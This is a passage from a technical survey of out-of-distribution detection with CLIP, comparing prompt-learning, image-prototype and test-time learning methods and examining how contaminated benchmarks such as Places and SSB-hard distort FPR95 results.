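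The loss has three parts. The first is the classification loss on the ID crops, with the OOD prompts added as extra candidates. The second lowers the known classes' share of the softmax on the outlier crops, and the third keeps the OOD prompts different from one another. Bai and colleagues hope that one of these prompts will come to mean something like "dog-like" and match a wolf better than "dog" does. This can fail if a dog fills the whole photograph, because even the 32 least similar crops may show dog fur, and the OOD prompts are then trained to match dogs.

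With four images per class, the average FPR95 on iNaturalist, Places and Textures was 26.1%, compared with 44.5% for untrained MCM. Most of the improvement came from the OOD prompts and the change of score. Using only the trained ID prompts with the MCM score gave 49.3%, worse than untrained MCM. Adding the OOD prompts to the MCM softmax lowered FPR95 to 42.5%, and switching to the ratio score lowered it to 26.1%.

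Bai and colleagues report an FPR95 12 points lower than LoCoOp's, but they used LoCoOp with the weaker MCM score. The LoCoOp paper's results with GL-MCM average 31.9% on the same three sets, which halves the difference. Bai and colleagues reported SUN separately, and their method's FPR95 there was 42.0%. Over all four sets, their method averages 30.1%, slightly worse than LoCoOp's 29.6%. However, they found that 145 of 400 randomly chosen SUN images showed ImageNet classes, so some of the apparent errors on SUN are correct acceptances.

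### Teaching CLIP to represent "no"

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* that adding prompts such as "a photo without a dog" to ordinary CLIP doesn't remove the need for training. When they compared dog photographs with texts for "dog", "cat", "no dog" and "no cat", the similarities overlapped almost completely.

CLIPN adds a second text encoder for negated texts. It starts as a copy of CLIP's text encoder and trains together with a set of "no" prompt vectors, while the two original encoders stay frozen. For an image embedding v, an ordinary text embedding t and a negated one n, the model computes the probability that the negated text fits better:

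q = exp(cos(v, n)/τ) / [exp(cos(v, t)/τ) + exp(cos(v, n)/τ)].

Training pushes q towards zero when the text is the image's own caption and towards one when it belongs to another image. A second loss pushes t and n to point in opposite directions. Adding it raised AUROC by 1.4 to 2.5 points on the four OOD sets.

CLIPN is trained on CC-3M, a general collection of about three million captioned pictures. It uses no ID images, so the user can train this zero-shot detector once and then supply any list of class names. Wang and colleagues caution that it may not work on specialised material such as medical or satellite images.

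At test time, the better of their two scores is

S(x) = Σₖ p(k | x) · (1 − qₖ).

In the earlier invented example, the wolf photograph had a probability of 0.98 for "dog" at τ = 0.01. If q is 0.7 for "dog", the photograph's score S(x) falls to about 0.3. Wang and colleagues also propose a rule that needs no threshold and rejects an image if 1 − S(x) is greater than the largest class probability. For the wolf, 1 − S(x) is about 0.7, less than 0.98, so the rule accepts it. Unless q is extremely high, the rule fails on the images for which an ordinary classifier is most overconfident. A threshold on S(x) avoids this problem.

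On ImageNet, CLIPN averaged an FPR95 of 31.1% and an AUROC of 93.1%, compared with 42.7% and 90.8% for MCM. But Wang and colleagues took MCM's results from its original paper and started CLIPN from a CLIP model trained on a different image-text collection, Laion-2B. The improvement may therefore partly reflect the different starting model.

### Negative prompts from ID images

NegPrompt also learns negation, but uses 16 ID images per class and no second encoder. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Transferable Negative Prompts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, first train CoOp and freeze its prompts. They then train two further sets of vectors, which work like the template "a photo of not a {label}". Combining these with each class name gives every class two negative prompts. The loss has three terms:

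- For each ID image, a softmax over all the negative prompts should be uniform.
- Each negative prompt should stay close to the ordinary prompt for its class, with a weight of 0.1. Otherwise, it could drift away from ID and OOD images alike.
- The negative prompts for one class should differ from each other, with a weight of 0.05.

The score is MCM with the negative prompts added to the denominator. The first term is smallest when an image is equally similar to all the negative prompts, whether that similarity is high or low, although Li and colleagues explain that it moves the negative prompts away from ID images. The learned vectors may therefore represent something useful for detection other than ordinary negation.

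NegPrompt's average FPR95 on ImageNet was 23.0%, compared with 28.7% for LoCoOp. Li and colleagues' four results for CoOp average 38.9%, about 16 points higher than NegPrompt's average, but they give CoOp's average as 51.7% and report a difference of about 28 points.

In the test with hunting dogs and other four-legged animals, NegPrompt had an FPR95 of 7.6%, compared with 56.4% for MCM. The energy score, adapted to CLIP without negative prompts, reached 8.4%, so changing the score alone provides most of NegPrompt's improvement over MCM in this test. As with Oxford Pets, MCM's softmax cancels the evidence that a dog photograph fits all the listed breeds, while the energy score keeps it.

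### Transfer to new classes

A user who adds a class to the list can keep CoOp's trained vectors and insert the new name, but this often reduces accuracy. In *Conditional Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained prompts on half of each dataset's classes and tested them on the other half. The table gives average accuracy over 11 datasets.

| Prompt | Classes used in training | New classes |
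|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 69.3% | 74.2% |
| CoOp | 82.7% | 63.2% |
| CoCoOp | 80.5% | 71.7% |

Compared with hand-written prompts, CoOp gained 13 points on the training classes and lost 11 on new ones. The loss was only 0.3 points on ImageNet but about 18 on a set of flower species. The hand-written prompts had an advantage because their designers had tuned them on all the classes.

CoCoOp (conditional context optimization) recovers most of the loss by using a small network to compute a vector from each image and adding it to the context vectors. Each image therefore needs its own pass through the text encoder, and Miyai and colleagues measured 149 milliseconds per image, compared with 2.6 for LoCoOp. CoCoOp was only slightly better than CoOp at detection, with an FPR95 of 35.5% against 36.8%. *MSGCoOp* (2025) describes later attempts to improve transfer, including ProGrad, which only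 allows updates that agree with CLIP's zero-shot predictions.

To test whether detection transfers to new classes, Li and colleagues trained on images from the first 100 ImageNet classes and then used all 1,000 names as the known classes. NegPrompt's average FPR95 rose only from 23.0% to 25.9%, while LoCoOp's rose from 28.7% to 37.1%. CoOp's rose to 45.3%, worse than MCM, which requires no training. Transfer was harder among similar classes. In the hunting-dog test, training on a tenth of the known classes raised NegPrompt's FPR95 from 7.6% to 19.9%.

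### Recent methods and DOT-OOD

More recent work combines several kinds of prompt or trains parts of the encoders. *Adaptive Multi-prompt Contrastive Network for Few-shot Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) uses some OOD prompts with fixed labels and others whose labels are learned vectors. Local-Prompt (2025) keeps the prompts for the whole image fixed and trains additional ones for image regions. It reached an FPR95 of 24.5% with 16 images per class.

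In *A Novel Fine-Tuned CLIP-OOD Detection Method with Double Loss Constraint*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) return to the problem of backgrounds, which they call Low Focus Attention. In heatmaps of CLIP-B/16, the image regions that most affect the output often include the background or unrelated objects. Lu and colleagues argue that the model can then classify an OOD image as ID if its background resembles those of ID images. Their evidence is a set of example heatmaps, which can't show how often the problem occurs or how many detection errors it causes.

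LoCoOp changes the text to reduce the influence of backgrounds. DOT-OOD, by Lu and colleagues, fine-tunes the deep layers of both encoders, so it goes beyond prompt learning. It adds two terms to the classification loss. One pulls a transformed image embedding towards the text embedding of the image's class, and the other pushes the transformed embedding away from images of other classes in the same batch. The transformation uses optimal transport, a way of matching two distributions at the lowest total cost, to match the entries of the image embedding with those of the text embedding.

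The transformed embedding may retain very little of the image. The cost of matching entry vᵢ with entry tⱼ is 1 − vᵢtⱼ. Entries of a 512-number vector of length one are typically about 0.04, so nearly all the costs are close to 1. The transformation then returns approximately a constant plus a multiple of the text embedding, and only the average entry of the image embedding affects the result. This would explain why adding the first term alone lowered FPR95 only from 18.6% to 18.5%, while adding the second alone lowered it to 15.9%. With both terms, FPR95 was 14.1% and AUROC was 96.6%.

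For these results, DOT-OOD used the CSP score, which compares how well an image matches the known names with how well it matches an expanded set of outside labels. The next table separates the effect of this score from the effect of training with 16 images per class.

| Score | FPR95, untrained CLIP | FPR95, after DOT-OOD | AUROC, untrained CLIP | AUROC, after DOT-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 42.6% | 32.9% | 90.6% | 92.1% |
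| GL-MCM | 35.1% | 32.2% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| NegLabel | 25.4% | 16.1% | 94.2% | 96.2% |
| CSP | 17.5% | 14.1% | 95.8% | 96.6% |

Untrained CSP beats Local-Prompt by seven points, and training adds just over three. With the MCM score, DOT-OOD performs about as well as LoCoOp did in 2023, when LoCoOp had an FPR95 of 34.0% and an AUROC of 92.7%. DOT-OOD's lead over earlier few-shot methods therefore comes more from the outside words than from the new training.

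Fine-tuning with the classification loss alone raised accuracy to 72.0%, about five points above CLIP's zero-shot accuracy. But when the fine-tuned model was used with CSP, FPR95 was 18.6%, one point worse than without training. As with CoOp, better classification did not bring better detection, even with a much stronger detection score.

### How much the results vary

A few-shot detector depends on which images the user labels, and repeated runs with new random choices give some idea of how much. Lu and colleagues list such results for 16 images per class, mostly from an earlier study that reran the older methods.

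| Method | Average FPR95 | FPR95 on iNaturalist | FPR95 on Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 35.1 ± 1.6% | 28.3 ± 4.7% | 41.9 ± 1.9% |
| LoCoOp | 29.5 ± 0.3% | 17.6 ± 2.2% | 45.3 ± 1.0% |
| ID-like prompts | 32.1 ± 1.1% | 9.7 ± 0.6% | 32.8 ± 5.1% |
| NegPrompt | 37.3 ± 1.4% | 37.8 ± 0.1% | 43.9 ± 9.1% |
| DOT-OOD | 14.1 ± 0.1% | 1.2 ± 0.0% | 22.5 ± 0.3% |

Results on single test sets varied more than the averages. NegPrompt's result on Textures varied by about nine points, which is more than the differences between most of the methods. The runs may also have used different starting values for the vectors, so the choice of images may not explain all of this variation. With only one or two images per class, the choice of images probably matters more.

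Differences between research groups can be larger still. LoCoOp's rerun is within a point of its original 28.7%, but NegPrompt's average is 37.3% in the rerun and 23.0% in the original paper. On iNaturalist, NegPrompt's figure is 37.8% in the rerun and 6.3% in the original. The variation between runs is far too small to explain these gaps. The original NegPrompt experiments used CLIP weights from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation, so a different starting model is one possible cause. NegPrompt does worse than LoCoOp and CoOp in the rerun, which reverses the original paper's ranking.

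## Combining text with image evidence

A photograph can fit a class name in meaning and still look wrong for the class. In *DualCnst*, Le, He and colleagues (2025) give the example of a zebra, which is close in meaning to a wild horse but easy to tell apart by its stripes. The modality gap adds to the problem by separating every class name from the photographs it stands for. Several later detectors therefore compare the test image with other images as well as with words. These other images come from labelled photographs of the known classes, an image generator, or the test images themselves.

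### Prototypes from labelled photographs

The simplest combination is the two-part MCM score that Wang and colleagues used to test the effect of the modality gap. One part uses class names, and the other uses average images of the classes.

The image half probably influences the combined score more than the text half, although the two have equal weights. In the earlier invented example, the dog photograph had an MCM score of 0.351 and the wolf 0.347. Suppose the dog photograph has similarities of 0.85, 0.68 and 0.50 with the average dog, cat and car images, and the wolf has 0.76, 0.66 and 0.48. The image half then gives 0.392 for the dog and 0.376 for the wolf, and the averages of the two halves are 0.372 and 0.361. The gap between these averages is wider than the gap between the MCM scores. Most of it comes from the image half, because similarities between images vary more than those between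 images and names.

Wang and colleagues developed this score into SUPREME, a few-shot method that trains on 16 images per class and leaves CLIP frozen. It changes the prompts and the embeddings:

1. To each learned prompt vector, add a vector computed from the image and a random vector b. The random vector comes from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the training images, which should reduce overfitting. At test time, b is the mean of that distribution.
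2. Train two linear maps, one from image embeddings to text embeddings and one in the opposite direction. A mapped image should match its own class name best, and mapping it back should recover the original embedding.

Let v be the image embedding, v′ its mapped version, T the text prototypes and P the image prototypes. If M is the MCM score, the new score is

S(x) = ¼ · [M(v, T) + M(v, P) + M(v′, T) + M(v′, P)].

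On ImageNet-1k, SUPREME had an average FPR95 of 20.7% over the usual four OOD sets. Scoring the trained model with plain MCM instead of the new score raised this to 26.0%. Computing the image prototypes from all the training images, instead of 16 per class, lowered FPR95 on Textures from 34.9% to 26.8% but raised it on the other three sets, so the average hardly changed. On OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, SUPREME had an FPR95 of 71.4% and an AUROC of 76.0%, about the same as NegLabel, which needs no training images.

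Wang and colleagues also measured the modality gap before and after training. It shrank from 0.87 to 0.61 for ImageNet images and from 0.98 to 0.72 for iNaturalist images, which are OOD. Yet SUPREME detected iNaturalist images better than those of any other test set, with an FPR95 of 5.9%. A smaller gap for ID images alone therefore can't explain the improvement.

Like CoCoOp, SUPREME has to encode all the class prompts again for every test image.

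### Pictures generated from names

DualCnst replaces the labelled photographs with synthetic ones. It needs no ID images and no training, so it is still zero-shot, although it relies on a second pretrained model, the image generator Stable Diffusion. It works as follows:

1. Use NegLabel to choose negative labels, and add them to the known class names.
2. Generate one picture for each name from the prompt "A photo of a <label>".
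3. Compare the test image with each picture, using features from several layers of CLIP's image encoder. Early layers respond more to shapes and textures, and the last layer more to meaning. The weighted average of the cosine similarities is s_img.
4. Combine this with the ordinary similarity between the test image and the name: s = α · s_img + (1 − α) · s_text, with α = 0.2.
5. Apply a softmax to the combined similarities and add up the shares of the known names.

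Generated pictures can have a large influence even when their weight is only 0.2. Suppose "wild horse" is a known class. A photograph of a wild horse has a similarity of 0.28 with the class name and 0.80 with the generated picture, while a photograph of a zebra has similarities of 0.27 and 0.60. The two photographs differ by only 0.01 in their similarity with the name. With a weight of 0.8 on the name and 0.2 on the picture, their combined similarities are 0.384 and 0.336, a difference of 0.048.

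Le and colleagues report that DualCnst lowered FPR95 on ImageNet-1k by 3.95 points for far-OOD images, 3.9 points for near-OOD images and 9.9 points when the ID images had undergone covariate shift. They also argue theoretically that averaging several similarities reduces random variation. With their weights, the variance would fall by about a third if the similarities were independent and had the same mean and variance. Neither condition is realistic, because features from different layers describe the same picture and the modality gap makes image-text similarities lower than those between images.

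The user can generate all the pictures in advance, but 1,000 classes and NegLabel's usual 10,000 words require 11,000 pictures. An ambiguous name can also lead to the wrong picture, e.g., an athlete for the dog breed "boxer".

### Learning from the test images

A detector could use images it has already rejected to recognise similar OOD images. AdaNeg, which Yabin Zhang and Lei Zhang introduced in 2024, keeps a memory for each of NegLabel's negative labels, fills it with features of test images that appear to be OOD, and uses these features as additional reference points. AdaNeg is zero-shot because it uses no labelled ID images, but it needs a stream of unlabelled test images. Compared with NegLabel, it lowered FPR95 by 11 points on SUN but by only about one point on Places.

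Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *TINS*, turn suspicious test images into new negative texts. Their detector starts with 2,000 words from WordNet, chosen for their distance from the average images of the known classes. It then processes each test image x, with embedding v, in five steps:

1. Score the image against the known names and all current negatives. If S(x) < 0.3, treat it as potentially OOD and continue. Otherwise, leave the memory unchanged.
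2. Insert a trainable vector into the prompt "a photo of" and let t be the resulting text embedding. Start from the stored word that fits best, and take 30 optimisation steps to reduce L = 1 − cos(t, v) + λ · (1/K) Σₖ [1 + cos(t, pₖ)], where pₖ is the average image embedding of class k and λ = 0.3. The first part pulls t towards the image, and the second pushes it away from the known classes.
3. Discard t if it is as close to any class's average image as that class's own name is. InterNeg uses the same filter for words.
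4. Otherwise, add t to a memory of up to 2,000 learned negatives. When the memory is full, favour the ones furthest from the known classes.
5. Score the image again with the updated memory.

If no stored word fits a wolf, the embedding of the first wolf photograph that scores below 0.3 acts as a new word for wolves. The next wolf photograph matches this embedding and gets a lower score, even if it looks more like a dog than the first one.

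TINS takes its average images from 16 training photographs per class, so it is few-shot by the definition used here, but Yang and colleagues list it under zero-shot methods in one comparison.

### How an early mistake spreads

The same procedure can mistakenly create a negative embedding from an image of a dog, even when "dog" is an ID label. Suppose a dog photographed from behind has a similarity of 0.25 with "dog" and 0.26 with a negative label. If we ignore the other words and use NegLabel's plain ratio score, the photograph scores 0.27, so the detector creates a negative embedding from it. A second dog seen from behind has a similarity of 0.26 with "dog" and 0.25 with the old negative label. It would score 0.73 without the new embedding, but its similarity of 0.28 with that embedding lowers its score to 0.11. The detector treats the second dog as OOD too and stores another embedding that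 fits dogs seen from behind.

Steps 2 and 3 of TINS are meant to prevent this, but they compare the new embedding only with the average image of each class. A dog in an unusual pose is far from the average dog, so its embedding could pass the filter. Step 5 then makes the error worse for that image, because the detector scores it again using a negative that was trained to match it.

A growing memory causes a second problem even if every stored item is correct. Each new negative adds to the denominator of the ratio score, so later images get lower scores than earlier ones. TINS therefore divides the negatives into five groups and uses the average within each group instead of the sum. It shuffles the negatives before grouping them, which spreads the learned ones across the groups.

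These measures matter more than the protection against mistakes. Without any of them, TINS had an average FPR95 of 44.3% on ImageNet-1k, far worse than NegLabel, which learns nothing from the test images. Grouping lowered it to 24.0%, and shuffling then lowered it to 9.9%. Keeping the new embeddings away from the known classes cut it by about another third, to 6.7%.

Learning from test images also makes the original vocabulary less important. When Yang and colleagues replaced WordNet with a list of common English words, a change that greatly weakens NegLabel, TINS's FPR95 rose only from 6.7% to 7.5%. However, training an embedding for each suspicious image reduced the speed from 263 images per second with no optimisation steps to 105 with 40, and needed up to 2 gigabytes of additional memory.

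### A memory of images

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DynProto*, store image features directly. Their method relies on the observation that OOD images assigned to the same known class tend to look alike. If the classifier labels many wolves "dog", the easily detected ones can help to identify the rest:

1. For the first five batches of 512 images, use MCM to find suspicious images. The threshold is the score below which 5% of the ID training images fall.
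2. Store the features of each suspicious image in a memory for its predicted class. Each memory holds 30 images, and new ones replace the oldest.
3. Divide each memory into clusters of similar images, and average each cluster to obtain an OOD prototype.
4. Score images with NegLabel's ratio, but use average ID images in place of the class names and OOD prototypes in place of the negative labels. Multiply the OOD sum by five.
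5. After the first five batches, use this new score to choose which images to store. For each batch, set the cut-off that divides the scores into the two most compact groups.

DynProto trains no weights, but it isn't zero-shot because it computes its ID prototypes from training images. After the first five batches, its score no longer compares images with text. It also works with ordinary image classifiers if MSP replaces MCM at the start. With a ResNet-50, it had an average FPR95 of 28.5% over six OOD sets, compared with 37.5% for the best competing method.

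The table compares the methods on ImageNet-1k with CLIP-B/16. The far-OOD column averages the usual four sets, and the near-OOD column averages NINCO and SSB-hard, another set of classes that resemble those in ImageNet.

| Method | Labelled ID images | Learns from test images | Far-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegLabel | None | No | 25.4% | 69.5% |
| SUPREME | 16 per class | No | 20.7% | 71.4% |
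| AdaNeg | None | Yes | 18.9% | 67.5% |
| InterNeg | 16 per class | Yes | 14.0% | 65.4% |
| TINS | 16 per class | Yes | 6.7% | 57.9% |
| DynProto | Training set | Yes | 9.5% | 44.3% |

DynProto's advantage on near-OOD images comes mostly from SSB-hard, where its FPR95 was 37.5%, compared with 61.7% for TINS. On NINCO, the two were close, at 51.0% and 54.1%. SSB-hard is much larger than NINCO, so DynProto had more unknown images to learn from, which may partly explain its success there.

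DynProto also needs far fewer computing resources than TINS. It reduced CLIP's speed from 453 to 429 images per second and used 22 megabytes more memory.

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) update both text and image references in *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models*. Their method, CoEvo, keeps one memory of negative texts and another of images, and adjusts the weight of each as it runs. They report a 46% reduction in FPR95 on ImageNet-1k compared with strong methods based on negative labels. This must be a relative reduction, because NegLabel's FPR95 is only 25.4%.

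### Stream order and the share of unknowns

Randomly changing the order of the test images had little effect on TINS. Over three random orders, its average FPR95 was 6.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. FPR95 fell to 3.6% when all the ID images came first and to 5.6% when all the OOD images came first. In the first case, the detector scores the ID images before learning from any real OOD images, so the new negatives can't lower their scores. In the second, it can fill its memory with OOD images before it scores a confusing ID image.

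Detection was harder when the mixture of OOD images changed over time. Yang and colleagues presented the four OOD sets one after another without clearing the memory. FPR95 on Textures was 10.1% when that set came first and 22.8% when it came last, after iNaturalist, SUN and Places, because old negatives had filled the memory and left less room for useful new ones. TINS reduces this problem by keeping embeddings that don't fit in the memory on a waiting list and later reconsidering some of them. Without the waiting list, FPR95 on Textures was 37.2% when that set came last.

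DynProto discards its oldest images for the same reason. In similar tests, this worked better than keeping the images with the lowest scores, because those images stayed in memory after the stream had changed.

The share of OOD images matters more than their order. Wu and colleagues varied this share for DynProto, using Textures as the OOD set, and measured the following FPR95 values.

| ID images : OOD images | NegLabel | DynProto | DynProto with added noise images |
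|---|---|---|---|
| 500 : 1 | 44.4% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| 100 : 1 | 43.8% | 29.2% | 25.4% |
| 50 : 1 | 44.1% | 15.9% | 14.0% |
| 1 : 1 | 42.1% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| 1 : 100 | 58.8% | 4.1% | 4.3% |

When OOD images are very rare, learning from the stream does more harm than good. Wu and colleagues attribute this to too little variety in the memory, but the memory probably also takes in ID images mistaken for OOD in the first batches. The starting threshold is set to wrongly select about 5% of ID images. With 500 ID images for every OOD image, a batch of 512 has about 26 wrongly selected ID images and at most one or two OOD images. With equal numbers of each, it has about 13 wrongly selected ID images and more than 100 correctly selected OOD images, if MCM detects 42% of Textures, as it did in their main test.

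The later cut-off has a similar weakness because it always divides a batch into two groups, even if every image is ID, and the lower-scoring group goes into the memory. Adding images of random noise to the stream helps because they form an obvious low-scoring group and pull the cut-off down. At a ratio of 500 to 1, this reduced FPR95 to 39.0%, slightly better than NegLabel.

TINS was less sensitive in a test with SUN as the OOD set. Its FPR95 rose from 2.5% with equal numbers to 12.2% at 50 to 1, where InterNeg's was 15.7%. Yang and colleagues did not test a ratio of 500 to 1.

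These experiments compute FPR95 after scoring the whole stream, using the threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images. A deployed system has to decide about each image as it arrives, with a threshold chosen earlier, and FPR95 does not measure how well that threshold works. If learning gradually lowers the scores of ID images, the old threshold will reject more than 5% of them, and the user will need new labelled images to detect this.

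### Multimodal language models

Multimodal language models take images as well as text and output text, so they could generate negative labels from an image. *Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses them this way in MM-OOD, which extends EOE. The language model generates names for possible unknowns, and CLIP computes the score.

For near-OOD detection, MM-OOD selects the photograph of each known class whose embedding is closest to the class average. It gives this photograph and the class name to the language model and asks for names of similar things outside the known classes. This version uses ID images, so it isn't zero-shot, although the paper presents the method that way.

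For far-OOD detection, showing a known class kept the suggestions too close to it. The method therefore uses no ID images, and this version is zero-shot:

1. Ask a language model to summarise the known classes in a few broad categories.
2. Ask for names of things outside these categories, and choose the one least like them.
3. Generate a picture of it with Stable Diffusion.
4. Show the picture to the multimodal model and ask for further names.

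The answers become a numerical score when CLIP compares the test image with all the names. After a softmax over the known and proposed names, the score is

S(x) = maxₖ p(k | x) − 0.25 · maxⱼ p(j | x),

where k runs over the known names and j over the proposed ones. A wolf loses points if "wolf" is among the proposals and fits well.

Xu and colleagues used LLaVA, an open multimodal model with 7 billion parameters, and tested far-OOD detection on sets of birds, cars, food and pets. With 12 proposed names per class, the average FPR95 was 1.43%. EOE averaged 1.65% with the same model and number of names, so showing the model images helped very little. Scoring images by their largest cosine similarity with the known names, which needs no language model, gave 1.59%. The gain over EOE was clearest on food, where FPR95 fell from 2.22% to 1.12%, but on birds it rose slightly, from 3.82% to 3.94%.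 These tests are too easy to show much difference between the methods.

MM-OOD can prepare its names before use, so it doesn't need to run the language model when scoring an image. *ANTS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead calls the multimodal model during testing. It collects suspicious test images, finds the known classes that look most similar to them, and prompts the model for negative labels based on both. The labels can then reflect the unknowns that actually appear, but if the method selects an image of a known object by mistake, that object can again become a negative label.

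A more direct approach would be to give the model each test image with the list of known classes and ask whether any of them fits. A plain yes or no gives the user no threshold to adjust, so the detector would need a graded score, such as the probability that the model assigns to "yes". MM-OOD's results don't show how accurate this would be, because its language model isn't used to judge test images. This approach would also require much more computation, since the full language model would have to run on every image, with all 1,000 class names in the prompt for ImageNet.

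## What the benchmarks measure

Huang and Li put together the usual test for ImageNet detectors in 2021 for MOS. The ID images show the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The OOD images come from iNaturalist (10,000 photographs of 110 plant species), SUN and Places (two collections of scenes) and Textures (5,640 images sorted by 47 patterns, such as "striped"). Papers usually report the average over the four sets, so scenes make up half of the result. Most ImageNet classes are animals or manufactured objects, but none of the four sets concentrates on them. Miyai and colleagues note that the known and unknown images are far apart in meaning, which may make them easy to separate. A detector can therefore do well on this test and still accept unknown images that are close in meaning to the known classes.

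### Near and far in OpenOOD

The ImageNet test in *OpenOOD v1.5* leaves out SUN and Places and divides its OOD sets into two groups:

- Near-OOD consists of SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21k, and NINCO, with 5,879 images from 64 classes.
- Far-OOD consists of iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, a varied set of photographs from the Open Images collection.

Sources disagree about whether iNaturalist is near-OOD. Li and colleagues list it as near-OOD, together with OpenImage-O, because they classify sets by similarity in meaning. In the first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD sets differ from the ID images only in meaning, while far-OOD sets also differ obviously in style. *OpenOOD v1.5* found that ImageNet's classes were too diverse for a clear division by meaning, so it classified sets by how well existing detectors did on them.

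This makes near-OOD harder than far-OOD by construction. Nearly all of those detectors used only images, and a set that is hard for them may not be as hard for a detector that uses text.

OpenOOD also sets aside 5,000 images from ImageNet's validation set and 1,763 from OpenImage-O for tuning. Many papers choose their settings on the same OOD sets they report results on, as NegLabel does with its number of words, which makes the results look better than a new user should expect. OpenOOD treats OOD as the positive class, so its FPR95 values are not comparable with those in most papers on CLIP.

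### Known objects in the OOD images

For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected by eye 400 random images from each of the common OOD sets except SUN, and found ImageNet objects in more than half of the Places images. Li and colleagues, however, write that the four usual sets "undergo rigorous filtering to ensure that no samples overlap with the ID classes".

Some of these errors affect whole categories. For example, Places has a class "hayfield", and ImageNet has a class "hay". Filtering by class name can miss such overlaps, but more careful filtering could remove them. Other errors occur in single images, such as a plane in a picture of the sky or a zebra in the "striped" category, and can't be found from class names alone. Even after an earlier group removed four patterns from Textures for overlapping with ImageNet classes, 20% of the remaining images still showed known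 objects.

Images of known classes in an OOD set raise a detector's measured FPR95. Suppose a set has 1,000 images and 595 of them show known classes, the rate that Bitterwolf and colleagues found in Places. A perfect detector rejects all of the other 405. At the usual threshold it accepts 95% of images of known classes, so it accepts about 565 of the 595, and its measured FPR95 is 56.5%. The table applies the same calculation to other sets.

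| OOD set | Group in OpenOOD v1.5 | Images with ID objects | FPR95 of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | Far | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| Textures | Far | 25.6% | 24.3% |
| SSB-hard | Near | 41.6% | 39.5% |
| Places | Not included | 59.5% | 56.5% |

With 400 images per set, the highest contamination rates are uncertain by about five points in either direction.

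Several published results are better than these "perfect" values. NegLabel's FPR95 on Places is 35.6%, so it must reject at least 40% of the images that show known objects. DynProto's FPR95 on SSB-hard is 37.5%, slightly below the value for a perfect detector. But its FPR95 of 51.0% on NINCO suggests that it is far from perfect, so it probably rejects many SSB-hard images that show known objects.

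A contaminated set can even reverse the order of two detectors. If p is the share of images with known objects, a the share of those that the detector accepts, and f its FPR95 on the genuine unknowns, the measured value is

p · a + (1 − p) · f.

Suppose detector A picks up known objects even in the background, with a = 0.8 and f = 0.2, and detector B often misses them, with a = 0.4 and f = 0.4. On Places, A gets 55.7% and B gets 40.0%, so B looks much better even though it accepts twice as many genuine unknowns.

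Bitterwolf and colleagues give a real example of this effect. A vision transformer confidently recognised a pole beside an empty desert road, but the test counted this as an error because the image came from an OOD set. A weaker ResNet-50 failed to recognise the pole and gave the image a low score, which the test counted as a correct rejection.

All of this depends on a strict definition, under which an image is OOD only if it contains no known object. A user who cares only about a picture's main subject might want the detector to reject the desert road. By that standard, the measured contamination would be lower, though hayfields would still count as hay. But ImageNet's own photographs often contain several objects, so a test that ignores background objects would need a rule for identifying the main object.

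### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects) to meet the strict definition. They chose candidate classes from existing collections and websites, and compared each with the ImageNet classes using dictionary definitions, biological taxonomy and Wikipedia. They excluded a class if it fitted any of the keywords for an ImageNet class. For example, they left out the Sumatran orangutan because ImageNet lists "orangutan" as a keyword, although the Latin name next to it refers only to the Bornean species.

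They then looked at every image themselves. To help them remember the 1,000 known classes, they displayed a vision transformer's five most likely ImageNet labels next to each picture. They removed doubtful cases, images in which a known object was even partly visible, and images that didn't show the intended subject, such as photos of animal tracks.

The resulting dataset is clean, but it isn't a random sample of unknown things. Of the 64 classes, 35 come from a collection of species photographs, and the researchers looked for difficult and varied classes. They recommend reporting results for each class because averages hide large differences. Their best detector, the Mahalanobis score on a pretrained vision transformer, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals as in-distribution, often confusing them with ImageNet's sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels.

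Cleaning the older sets removed false errors, which lowered FPR95 and widened the gaps between methods. With a vision transformer, removing the images with known objects from Places lowered FPR95 by 19.6 points for MSP and 26.3 points for the Mahalanobis score, the better detector. On Species, which was also contaminated, the reductions were 25.6 and 33.2 points.

The ranking of the methods sometimes changed as well. With a network called XCiT, MSP had a lower FPR95 than kNN on the full Species sample (79.8% against 82.5%) but a higher one on the cleaned sample (69.2% against 65.7%). The difference on the cleaned sample is only six images out of about 170, so it is weak evidence that kNN is better. Small leads on the full sets are also weak evidence that one method is better than another.

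OpenOOD's near-OOD average weights NINCO and SSB-hard equally. More than 40% of the images in SSB-hard show known objects, so separate figures for the two sets are more informative. ImageNet-OOD is a later alternative. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it as a clean, manually selected set of 31,807 images from 637 classes.

### Whether pretraining reveals the unknowns

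Even a clean test may not show how a detector handles something new, because CLIP's training data very probably include images of ferns, kitchens and striped fabric, along with their names. A detector that uses text can then reject a photograph of a fern because it recognises the fern.

CLIP wouldn't have learned which words describe an object that appeared in no training caption, such as a machine part designed last month. The part might match all the class names poorly, so the detector would still reject it, or it might match the name of an older part well enough to be accepted. Tests with images of ferns and kitchens don't show which is more likely, so high scores on them may not carry over to new kinds of objects. Detectors with negative labels seem most vulnerable to this problem, because they rely on CLIP connecting the right words with the unknown object.

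The usual reply relies on the definition by Miyai and colleagues, under which the user's list of classes determines what is OOD. For a user who wants to keep wolves out of a collection of dog photographs, a model that can already recognize wolves is a better tool.

The reply settles which answers are correct, but not whether success on OOD classes familiar from pretraining predicts success on unfamiliar ones. A direct test would compare OOD classes that are common in the pretraining captions with classes that are rare or absent, matching the two groups for how closely they resemble the known classes. This would require a model with searchable training data, or photographs of things that first appeared after the data were collected.

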